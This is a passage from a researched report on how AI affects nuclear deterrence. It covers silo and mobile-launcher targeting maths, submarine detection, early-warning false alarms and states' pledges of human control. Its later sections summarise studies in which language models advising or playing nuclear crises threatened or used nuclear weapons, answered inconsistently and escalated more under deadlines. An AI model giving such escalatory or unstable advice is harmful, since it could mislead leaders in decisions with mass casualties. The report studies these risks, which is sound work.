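If the lethal radius and the median miss distance are both 200 metres, the exponent is 1 and p is 0.50. If the miss distance falls to 100 metres, the ratio of radius to miss distance is 2, so the exponent is 2², or 4, and p rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94.

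The effect is even larger when an attacker fires two warheads at each of 100 silos. Each silo has a 25 per cent chance of surviving two of the less accurate warheads, so about 25 silos would survive. With the more accurate warheads, the expected number of surviving silos is 0.4.

Real missiles have improved by similar amounts. According to Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the median miss distance of the American Minuteman III missile has fallen from 183 metres in 1985 to about 120 metres in the current version, and the chance that two of its warheads would destroy a Russian silo has risen from 79 per cent to about 96 per cent.

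The formula does not account for missiles that break down. If one in ten never arrives, the expected number of surviving silos in the example rises from 0.4 to about 2.4. Sending a third warhead to each silo would bring the number back to 0.4. Planners used to avoid this because the first explosions could wreck the warheads behind them, but Press says better accuracy has greatly reduced that problem. A warhead that arrives now usually destroys the silo, so a later one is needed mainly when an earlier one breaks down on the way and therefore cannot damage it.

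CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* applies this kind of calculation to China's new silo fields. It finds that China should expect none of its present silos to survive an American nuclear attack. Even if China fills the new fields with armed missiles by 2035, only two or three would survive. This assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land.

AI contributed little to any of this. The accuracy came mostly from better gyroscopes, accelerometers and fuzes, and anyone can find a silo field on commercial satellite images.

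Greater accuracy might also make an attack seem less monstrous to the leader deciding whether to order it. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that an attack on American silos with today's warheads could kill between one and seven million people. If accuracy improved tenfold, warheads with a thousandth of the explosive power would destroy the same silos and might kill 10,000 to 40,000 people. That accuracy would require warheads that can steer as they fall and navigation sensors that so far exist only in laboratories. Even then, an attack on the whole American nuclear force would kill several million people, because destroying bomber bases and deeply buried command posts would still require large warheads.

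### Launchers that move

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks, which can leave their garrisons in a crisis. A truck is easy to destroy, so its safety depends on the attacker not knowing where it is. Twenty minutes after a satellite photographs it, a truck driving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes the area is only about 20 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the time.

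The last column of the table assumes that one nuclear warhead wrecks every truck within 3 kilometres. The real numbers would be higher, because circles must overlap to cover an area fully.

| Time since the truck was seen | Farthest it can have gone | Area to search or destroy | Fewest warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 12 |
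| 40 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 45 |

Fetter and Sankaran's own estimates are similar. They think it would take up to a dozen warheads to destroy a truck confined to one road, and at least several dozen to destroy one that can use many roads or drive off-road.

AI shortens the time between taking the picture and choosing a target. Software can spot the truck in seconds, and a program like the Maven Smart System can propose a weapon. But a long-range missile needs 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. Suppose analysts and officers take 20 minutes and the missile takes another 20. Cutting their part to one minute shrinks the area the truck could have reached from 1,257 square kilometres to about 346. Even instant analysis would leave 314 square kilometres, because the truck can keep moving while the missile is in flight.

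To reduce the area to 20 square kilometres, the attacker needs a weapon that is already close, such as a drone circling overhead, or a missile that can receive new directions in flight. The United States does not let its nuclear missiles receive information after launch, for fear that an enemy would interfere. AI might help more by predicting where the trucks will go. Press describes how American forces spent years learning the routes and habits of Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. Software is good at finding such patterns.

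A satellite also has to see the truck first. One American company, Planet, has 21 camera satellites that together photograph a chosen spot about six times a day, and it plans to raise that to 30. Even 30 visits a day would leave an average gap of 48 minutes, long enough for a truck to drive 24 kilometres. Over land, darkness and cloud make such cameras useless about 70 per cent of the time.

Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, and they have become much cheaper. A 2007 study for the US Congress estimated that adding one military radar satellite would cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million, although each covers only about a hundredth as much ground. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface persistently. AI matters most for analysing the images, because no group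 of human analysts could look through that many.

The software would have to be extremely accurate. If there were a million other vehicles for every launcher, and the software mistook one in 10,000 of them for a launcher, it would produce about 100 false targets for every real one. The forest roads around a known missile base would have fewer other vehicles per launcher, so the software would produce fewer false targets there. Using several sensors would also reduce the number. If a camera and a radar each made this mistake independently, both would be wrong about only one vehicle in 100 million, although a good decoy would fool both.

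Software can also overestimate its own accuracy. The US Air Force tested a program that had learned to recognise a missile from one angle. When the angle changed, its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, while its own estimate was 90 per cent. That test dates from 2021 or earlier, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. But a president deciding whether to attack would depend on the program's estimate of its accuracy as much as on the accuracy itself.

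The closest recent test in war involved conventional missiles. In June 2025, after years of spying, Israel hunted Iran's mobile launchers, partly with drones it had smuggled into the country. It claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. According to CSIS, Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles and later waves only tens. Nobody has shown how much AI contributed. The campaign greatly weakened Iran's retaliation, but if Iran's missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the two-thirds of its launchers that survived could have been enough to destroy Israel.

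### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them. Only low-pitched sound travels far underwater, and waves, animals and a growing number of ships make background noise that can mask it. Sam Winter-Levy, who has written about AI and nuclear deterrence, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide.

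Other ways of detecting submarines work only at short range. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive detects a submarine only ten times as far away. Ordinary magnetic detectors work at a few hundred metres. Quantum sensors, which exploit how easily tiny physical systems are disturbed, might work at a few kilometres, or perhaps 10 kilometres at the theoretical limit. Even then, engineers would have to cancel out natural changes in the Earth's field that are far larger than the submarine's signal.

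Fetter and Sankaran estimate how many sensors or drones with such ranges it would take to search the ocean for submarines. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area at once would take nearly four million sensors. Sweeping it once a day would take 10,000 drones in the air at all times, roughly the number of airliners flying at any moment.

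AI can combine weak acoustic, magnetic and radar signals and find patterns that a human analyst would miss, but it cannot recover a signal that no sensor received.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about finding submarines. He suggests that radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines and that satellite lasers could detect even stationary ones within 200 metres of the surface, at least in clear weather. However, only a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, and one travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves. Radar satellites might therefore do little more than persuade captains to go slowly and stay deep.

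The size of the ocean protects some navies better than others. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Press says that at times the United States was trailing all of them, and that Moscow often did not know how exposed they were. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at trailing submarines than most people realise, but does not agree that it could ever have disarmed the Soviet Union. China has a similar problem today. CSIS says Chinese missile submarines are far noisier than American or Russian ones and would probably have to stay in protected waters near home, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States.

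A new submarine may serve for 40 years, so a navy also has to plan for sensors that nobody has invented yet. That planning becomes harder if AI speeds up sensor research. Press therefore thinks it unwise to rely on submarines alone and recommends a mixture of forces, so that one breakthrough cannot expose them all.

### Why a disarming strike would still be a gamble

An attacker that is very likely to destroy any one launcher may still be unlikely to destroy them all. If it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 mobile launchers, its chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. On average, two would survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 200, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each.

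This calculation assumes that the attack on each launcher succeeds or fails independently, but real failures would probably happen together. An average of 99 per cent could also describe a plan that destroys all 200 launchers 99 times in 100 and none of them the other time. That plan has a much better chance of total success, but its planners would have to know that the figure was 99 per cent and not 80, and they could not find out by trying the plan.

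Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a military can practise following one submarine but cannot rehearse an attack on every submarine, silo and truck at once. Nor can it test a cyberattack on a rival's real command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and she doubts that the president would simply believe it.

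The defender can add to the uncertainty cheaply. It can hang netting over roads, drive its launchers faster, build decoys, jam radars and play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary lorry, which no one could have picked out in satellite pictures from the hundreds of thousands of real ones. People can also make small changes to an object or image that cause software to misread it, and the same changes often work on programs they have never seen.

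Press thinks this kind of trickery worked mainly on early AI, and that software trained on more data will be harder to fool. He may be right about individual tricks, but a country can save its best ones for a war, so the attacker would first encounter them when its software had to work without error. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missile defences failed at first because Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell. Engineers had to change the software 11 times, which an attacker in a nuclear war would not have time to do.

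The defender may also launch its nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands, so that the attacker's warheads hit empty silos. The United States keeps this option, known as launch on warning, and Putin has said that Russia's doctrine relies on it. CSIS doubts that China can do this reliably yet, because the country has only three early-warning satellites in orbit. Launch on warning makes a disarming strike much harder, but it also means that a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

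Specialists disagree about whether a strike that destroyed most of an enemy's nuclear weapons would be worthwhile. Many academics think not, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal could devastate the United States. The American government has long held that limiting the damage matters, because losing two cities is far better than losing 20. CSIS estimates, using a model, that an American attack in the 2030s, with Chinese mobile forces on high alert, would leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads.

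In peacetime, the threat of retaliation with 30 surviving warheads should be more than enough to deter anyone. But a leader who is convinced that a nuclear attack is coming will compare being hit by 30 warheads after striking first with being hit by several hundred after waiting. Better counterforce weapons are most tempting at that moment, so they can damage crisis stability even if they never make a perfect strike possible.

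### Would a large lead in AI change the answer?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive if AI improves gradually, because defenders will have time to respond. They worry more about a period in which one side improves faster than the other can adapt. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or underwater drones, but it might miss a sudden improvement in its enemy's ability to analyze the images it already collects.

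Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, predicted that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would all lose the ability to conceal their retaliatory forces at about the same time, 20 to 25 years later. None could then be sure of responding to a nuclear attack, which is the "conundrum" of her title. She suggested that being equally exposed might be stabilising, since any extra missile a country built would be exposed too.

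The example of Arvia and Belmark suggests the opposite. Arvia's threshold for striking first was a 60 per cent chance of being attacked, and being able to disarm Belmark lowered it to 20 per cent. If each can disarm the other, both have the lower threshold, and each knows that the other has it. Gottemoeller recognises this pressure to "use or lose" the weapons. She proposes that governments agree not to target one another's retaliatory forces, and she thinks hitting a large mobile force would remain extraordinarily difficult.

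Pimpale argues that one country could get far ahead of its rival. He thinks a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by doing most of the engineering and office work. The leading country could then afford huge fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices for every new missile.

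His own figures make this look harder than he suggests. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. A tenfold cut in the interceptor's price would only make the two equal. The price would have to fall a hundredfold, to $100,000, to give the defender the tenfold advantage he describes.

Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 31 and 51 per cent of their money on making and launching their products. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall only to roughly a third to a half of their current level. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale thinks that is possible, since a $100,000 satellite component may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of materials.

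A rival would also notice most of these projects before they were finished. Pimpale accepts that the rival could respond by building more weapons, sabotaging the leader's AI or seeking a treaty, though he doubts that a country so far ahead would want one. His argument is strongest if AI speeds up factories as well as research, because the rival would then have less time to react. If AI doesn't speed up factories, a country with a large lead in AI would still need years to build and launch its satellites and interceptors, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case for deterrence would mostly hold.

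### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 is the clearest example of a state without nuclear weapons damaging the nuclear forces of a state that has them. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by truck and used them to hit bombers parked in the open. CSIS counts 40 aircraft and cites experts who think Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. American officials gave Reuters much lower figures at the time, about 20 aircraft hit and ten destroyed.

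The bases of these bombers were well known, so AI was not needed to find them. Ukraine's security service said software guided some drones after they lost their radio links. The raid did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, since most of its long-range warheads are on missiles. But Russia will struggle to replace the aircraft, and every nuclear-armed state now has to consider that lorries near its air bases might be hiding drones.

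Attacks like this can happen in a war that nobody intends to become nuclear. The bombers were a legitimate target for Ukraine because they had been launching conventional missiles at its cities. The same aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, so a raid that protects Ukrainian cities also weakens Russia's nuclear force.

A war over Taiwan would create the same problem on a larger scale. China has regional missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the United States would want to destroy them before they hit its ships and air bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that Chinese leaders could see such strikes as the start of an attempt to disarm them. China might in turn attack American early-warning satellites, which help regional missile defences but would also detect a nuclear attack on the United States.

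Command networks are entangled too. If the same cables and radio stations carry orders to conventional and nuclear units, bombing them to stop a conventional attack could cut a government off from its nuclear forces. Even spying can cause alarm, because a government that finds an intruder in its command network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to read messages or to block them.

AI could make these accidents more likely by speeding up conventional war. Targeting software can identify a truck as a missile launcher, but an image of a missile's exterior does not show what kind of warhead is inside. If officers are approving hundreds of targets a day, they have little time to check whether each one belongs to a nuclear brigade.

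### What fear alone can do

A state may act as if its nuclear forces are vulnerable even when they are not. Suppose Belmark has 400 missiles and needs 100 of them to survive an attack. Its planners hear that Arvia has new software for finding launchers, and they guess that an attack would now destroy between half and nine-tenths of their force, leaving between 40 and 200 missiles. To have 100 left in the worst case, Belmark would need 1,000 missiles. If it built them, Arvia would face 600 more missiles, even if the software turned out to be useless.

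Belmark could instead send its launchers out of their garrisons early in a crisis, which makes them safer but looks like preparation for an attack. It could let local commanders fire without orders from the capital, in case Arvia cut communications. Or it could adopt launch on warning. Winter-Levy points out that such steps protect the force but lead to more accidents, and that even driving launchers faster makes a crash more likely.

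China's nuclear build-up may be partly a response to this kind of threat. CSIS reports that Chinese strategists increasingly fear that American non-nuclear weapons could destroy China's nuclear forces. They believe that China can be secure with fewer weapons than the United States, but only if enough would survive an attack to retaliate. In 2022 China and Russia jointly condemned American plans to combine missile defences with precise conventional weapons for "disarming strikes".

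CSIS expects almost none of China's silos to survive an attack, so China probably has other reasons for building them. Silos are quick to build, and an attacker has to use warheads on each one. China may also want status and bargaining power. Americans who look only at the growing number of Chinese missiles may think that China wants superiority, even if Chinese planners are looking only at the accuracy of American warheads and may think that they are still far too weak.

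### Warheads per target

Limits on warheads make a disarming strike harder because they force the attacker to choose between targets. Under New START, the United States could deploy 1,550 warheads. If it kept half of them to deter Russia, as CSIS assumes, it would have 775 for China. Aiming two at each of the 350 silos China is expected to have added by the 2030s would use 700. At 12 warheads per mobile launcher, the remaining 75 could cover the 20-minute search areas of only six launchers. If the United States doubled its deployed force, which is roughly the most its stored warheads would allow, it could cover about 70 launchers.

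Press points out that this protection is weaker than it used to be. When only nuclear weapons could destroy a silo, a treaty that cut both sides' nuclear missiles reduced the weapons available for an attack along with the targets. Today a treaty might cut Belmark to 100 nuclear missiles and leave Arvia free to buy any number of accurate conventional ones. Negotiators who want low limits on warheads therefore have to consider conventional missiles as well, and perhaps missile defences.

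Inspections help in a different way, by showing how many warheads each missile carries. If each warhead had an even chance of destroying its target, Arvia's 400 missiles would leave Belmark with 200 missiles if each carried one warhead, but with only 50 if each carried three. Satellites cannot see inside the nose of a missile, so without warhead inspections like New START's, Belmark's planners would have to prepare for three. However, even inspectors could not measure how well Arvia's software finds trucks.

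## What happens when AI advises on nuclear warning and use?

A government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may plan to launch them on warning, which would leave its officers only minutes to work out whether an alarm was real. They would depend on nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to warn of attack and to order or restrain the use of its nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has said that it would let AI order a launch. AI is more likely to influence the decision earlier, through the alarms, assessments and options that reach the leader.

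### From the satellite to the president

American satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust about a minute after launch. Officers at a warning centre in Colorado check that the sensors are working, try to rule out tests and space rockets, and report how confident they are that an attack is under way. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and England then pick up the approaching warheads, giving the officers a second kind of evidence. If the attack still looks real, senior commanders brief the president by telephone on options that planners prepared long before. The president picks one and reads out a code to prove who is speaking. Crews of land-based missiles can fire within minutes of receiving the order.

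The times below are rough. The real ones depend on where the missile starts and how quickly people come to the phone.

| Step | Long-range missile from Russia | Submarine missile fired near the American coast |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight time | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Detecting and assessing the attack | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Gathering commanders and briefing the president | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
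| Sending the order and launching land-based missiles | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time left to decide | 12 minutes | None |

Software can speed up the assessment, but it can't shorten the time officers must wait for the warheads to rise above the radars' horizon. If a nearby submarine fired the missiles, the United States might not be able to launch its land-based missiles before they were hit, even if the president decided at once. Retaliation would then depend mostly on American submarines, which would not have to launch immediately.

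AI already has some part in the American nuclear system. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who told Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large amounts of data. Those data could be anything from maintenance records to early warning. In 2024 the command's head saw potential for AI to integrate conventional and nuclear forces more effectively. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns that joining the two command networks could let a software fault on the conventional side affect nuclear operations.

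Far less is public about what AI does in the Russian and Chinese command systems. Russia inherited an older kind of automation, a system called Perimeter that the Soviet Union built in the 1980s. It could pass on launch orders if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had gone silent, though officers in a bunker reportedly still had to agree. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was in service. All three governments have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use, though in different words.

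### Who decides, and who shapes the decision

Only the president can decide to use American nuclear weapons (Brookings, *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, 2020). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), the president need not consult anyone first, and no official, court or member of Congress can lawfully stop the order. Wellerstein (2020), a historian of nuclear weapons, wrote that one leader appeared to hold this authority in practically every nuclear-armed state. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks some other nuclear-armed states have safer chains of command than the United States.

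When one person has only a few minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, whoever prepares the briefing has great influence. An AI system with no launch authority could still label an attack "high confidence" or leave "wait for the radar" off the list of options. Kimball describes proposals for algorithms that would draw up new targets during an attack. He also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's first joint AI centre. Shanahan fears that software that merges many sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in what leaders are seeing.

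People can rush a president too. Before language models were a common concern, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) called for major changes to the American launch procedure, partly to keep a president from being pushed into retaliating in haste.

### How a crisis changes the meaning of an alarm

The same alarm can be almost certainly false in a quiet year and probably real in a crisis. A warning system that detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days would produce about one false alarm every three years.

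Suppose also that the chance of an attack in any period is 1 in 100,000. In ten million periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

Now a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100. In 10,000 such periods there would again be 100 attacks and 99 real alarms, but only about ten false ones. An alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. In general, if a is the chance of an attack before the alarm, d is the share of attacks that the system detects and f is its false-alarm rate:

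chance that an alarm is real = da / (da + f(1 − a))

In the earlier example, Arvia's leaders preferred to strike once they thought an attack was more than 60 per cent likely. With this warning system, their estimate after an alarm would be far below that level in quiet times and far above it in a crisis.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. That expectation came from his own idea of how a war would begin, which the satellites could not measure. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile exhaust.

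AI could improve a warning system by detecting more attacks or by raising fewer false alarms. The table shows the probability that an alarm would be real after each change.

| Warning system | Quiet times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | 1% | 91% |
| Detects 99.9% of attacks | 1% | 91% |
| Gives a tenth as many false alarms | 9% | 99% |
| Gives a hundredth as many false alarms | 50% | 99.9% |
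| Needs two such sensors, with independent errors, to agree | 91% | 99.99% |

Detecting more attacks barely changes the figures, because the original system misses so few. Cutting false alarms helps much more, but even if there were a hundredth as many, half of all alarms in quiet times would still be false. Requiring two sensors to agree works best, which is why American officers look for both satellite and radar evidence. If a single program interpreted both, one fault might make it misread both, and much of this benefit could disappear.

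Better sensors also cannot show leaders how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose leaders believe the chance was 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10,000. They will think the alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real, when the correct figure is 9 per cent. Leaders form that belief from intelligence reports, news and advice, which language models can now help to write. The KGB had already used a computer to inform such beliefs in the early 1980s, when it ran a model comparing Soviet and American strength. Soviet leaders then feared a surprise attack that Washington was not planning.

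A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because rivals move their forces, jam radars and break into computers. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, to 1 per cent, an alarm during the crisis would have only a 50 per cent chance of being real.

### Eight models and 380,000 answers

The largest test of language models on nuclear policy is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. It gives eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, the model advises a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate in a crisis. Three groups of 25 cover whether to cooperate with arms control, whether to pursue nuclear weapons and how strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme.

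Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios based on research on past crises, and other experts reviewed them. The team then varied which country made the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for 380,560 answers in all.

In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Baidu's ERNIE threatened or used nuclear weapons least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and the Chinese model GLM did so most often, in 23 per cent. A model that picked at random would have done so 40 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the models' nuclear answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. However, Gemini was also the model most likely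 not to escalate.

The models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question with the options in a new order. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, with rates from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of escalation prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Some of this variation comes from the researchers' settings, which leave some randomness in each answer. Reducing that randomness would make the answers more consistent, but a model could then give the same bad advice every time.

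In otherwise identical situations, the models chose a nuclear option in an average of 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter an Indian invasion, and in a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

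Adding pressure to the wording had less effect. The researchers added sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. When the added text raised a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek changed significantly, by 5.4 points.

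A model that is cautious in a crisis may still be a poor adviser on treaties. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM declined in 72 per cent of answers and Gemini in 69 per cent, while ERNIE cooperated in 59 per cent and GPT in 56 per cent. Almost every model advised almost every country against building nuclear weapons.

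### Three models play a nuclear crisis

The benchmark consists of separate questions, whereas a real crisis unfolds over many decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and the opponent could not detect the substitution. At least one such accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

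Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The figures for all-out war come from only three cases. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into all-out war.

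GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne concedes that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, testing an AI adviser without time pressure could miss how it behaves when a president has 12 minutes to decide.

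After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

Older models behaved similarly in two 2024 wargame studies that Jensen and colleagues summarise. In one, by Rivera and colleagues, models ran invented countries, and most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in an American-Chinese crisis without nuclear options, and found the models could be more aggressive. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

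### What do forced choices say about real advisers?

GPT-5.2 took part in both 2026 studies. It chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games. This is partly because a game offers many chances to use them, but at 2 per cent a turn, only about 28 per cent of typical 16-turn games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models played leaders in a contest that one side had to win, and some of those leaders had a reputation for taking risks.

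A real adviser could ask for more information, suggest calling an ally or reject the question. In a test on a small sample, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options. The models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 arms control answers. In all 14, the model proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A government that would sign a treaty only if it included inspections has to answer "do not cooperate" when the only alternative is "cooperate". The high refusal rates may therefore be due more to the limited options than to the models themselves.

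The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. People can be surprisingly willing to use nuclear weapons in hypothetical cases. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that a clear majority of Americans in a survey would approve a nuclear strike killing two million Iranian civilians if they believed it would save 20,000 American soldiers. Experts might be more cautious than the public, but nobody has tested them on these 151 scenarios.

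These studies therefore can't predict how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use. The inconsistency in the models' answers is harder to dismiss, because it would also occur when advising a real president. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in four, a president who asks once and gets that recommendation can't know that the model usually answers differently. Asking the model several times and showing the president where its answers disagree would help.

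Country names could also affect a model's predictions about enemies. A model that associates North Korea with nuclear threats might overestimate how likely North Korea is to attack. Officers who relied on that estimate would take a false alarm more seriously, as they would in a crisis, because an attack would already seem more likely. The benchmark did not test such predictions, so this is only a possibility, but researchers could test it with real countries and past crises.

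### Seven promises of human control

All nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) |
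| Britain | It will maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| France | It will keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use (2022, with Britain and the United States) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (2026) |
| China | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) |
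| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) |
| Pakistan | It supports human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The joint statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 was an achievement for two rivals, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans involved also covers "informing" that decision, which includes the warning and advice that reach the leader. But it does not keep AI out of that work. A government could have software write the whole assessment and an officer approve it, and still say that a human was involved.

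The states have not agreed on what human control means. Russia opposes including phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. The United States drafted a declaration on military AI in 2023 that included human control of nuclear weapons, but Kimball points out that the published version left it out. None of these promises comes with inspections. Nobel laureates and nuclear experts asked for much more in an appeal in Rome in July 2026.

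The UN General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command in 2025. In November, its disarmament committee approved a resolution by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to nine, again with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that bar AI systems from independently initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons.

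None of the nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution demanding human control, although seven of them had endorsed such control. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school.

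That does not prove that their promises are insincere. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could object to this and still intend to keep humans in control. The American delegation complained of a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology" in response to a broader resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to five. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

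*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. RSIS gives it more credit for keeping governments talking. The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). On 4 December 2026, 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons, none of which has any, had called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

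### Would the human notice a mistake?

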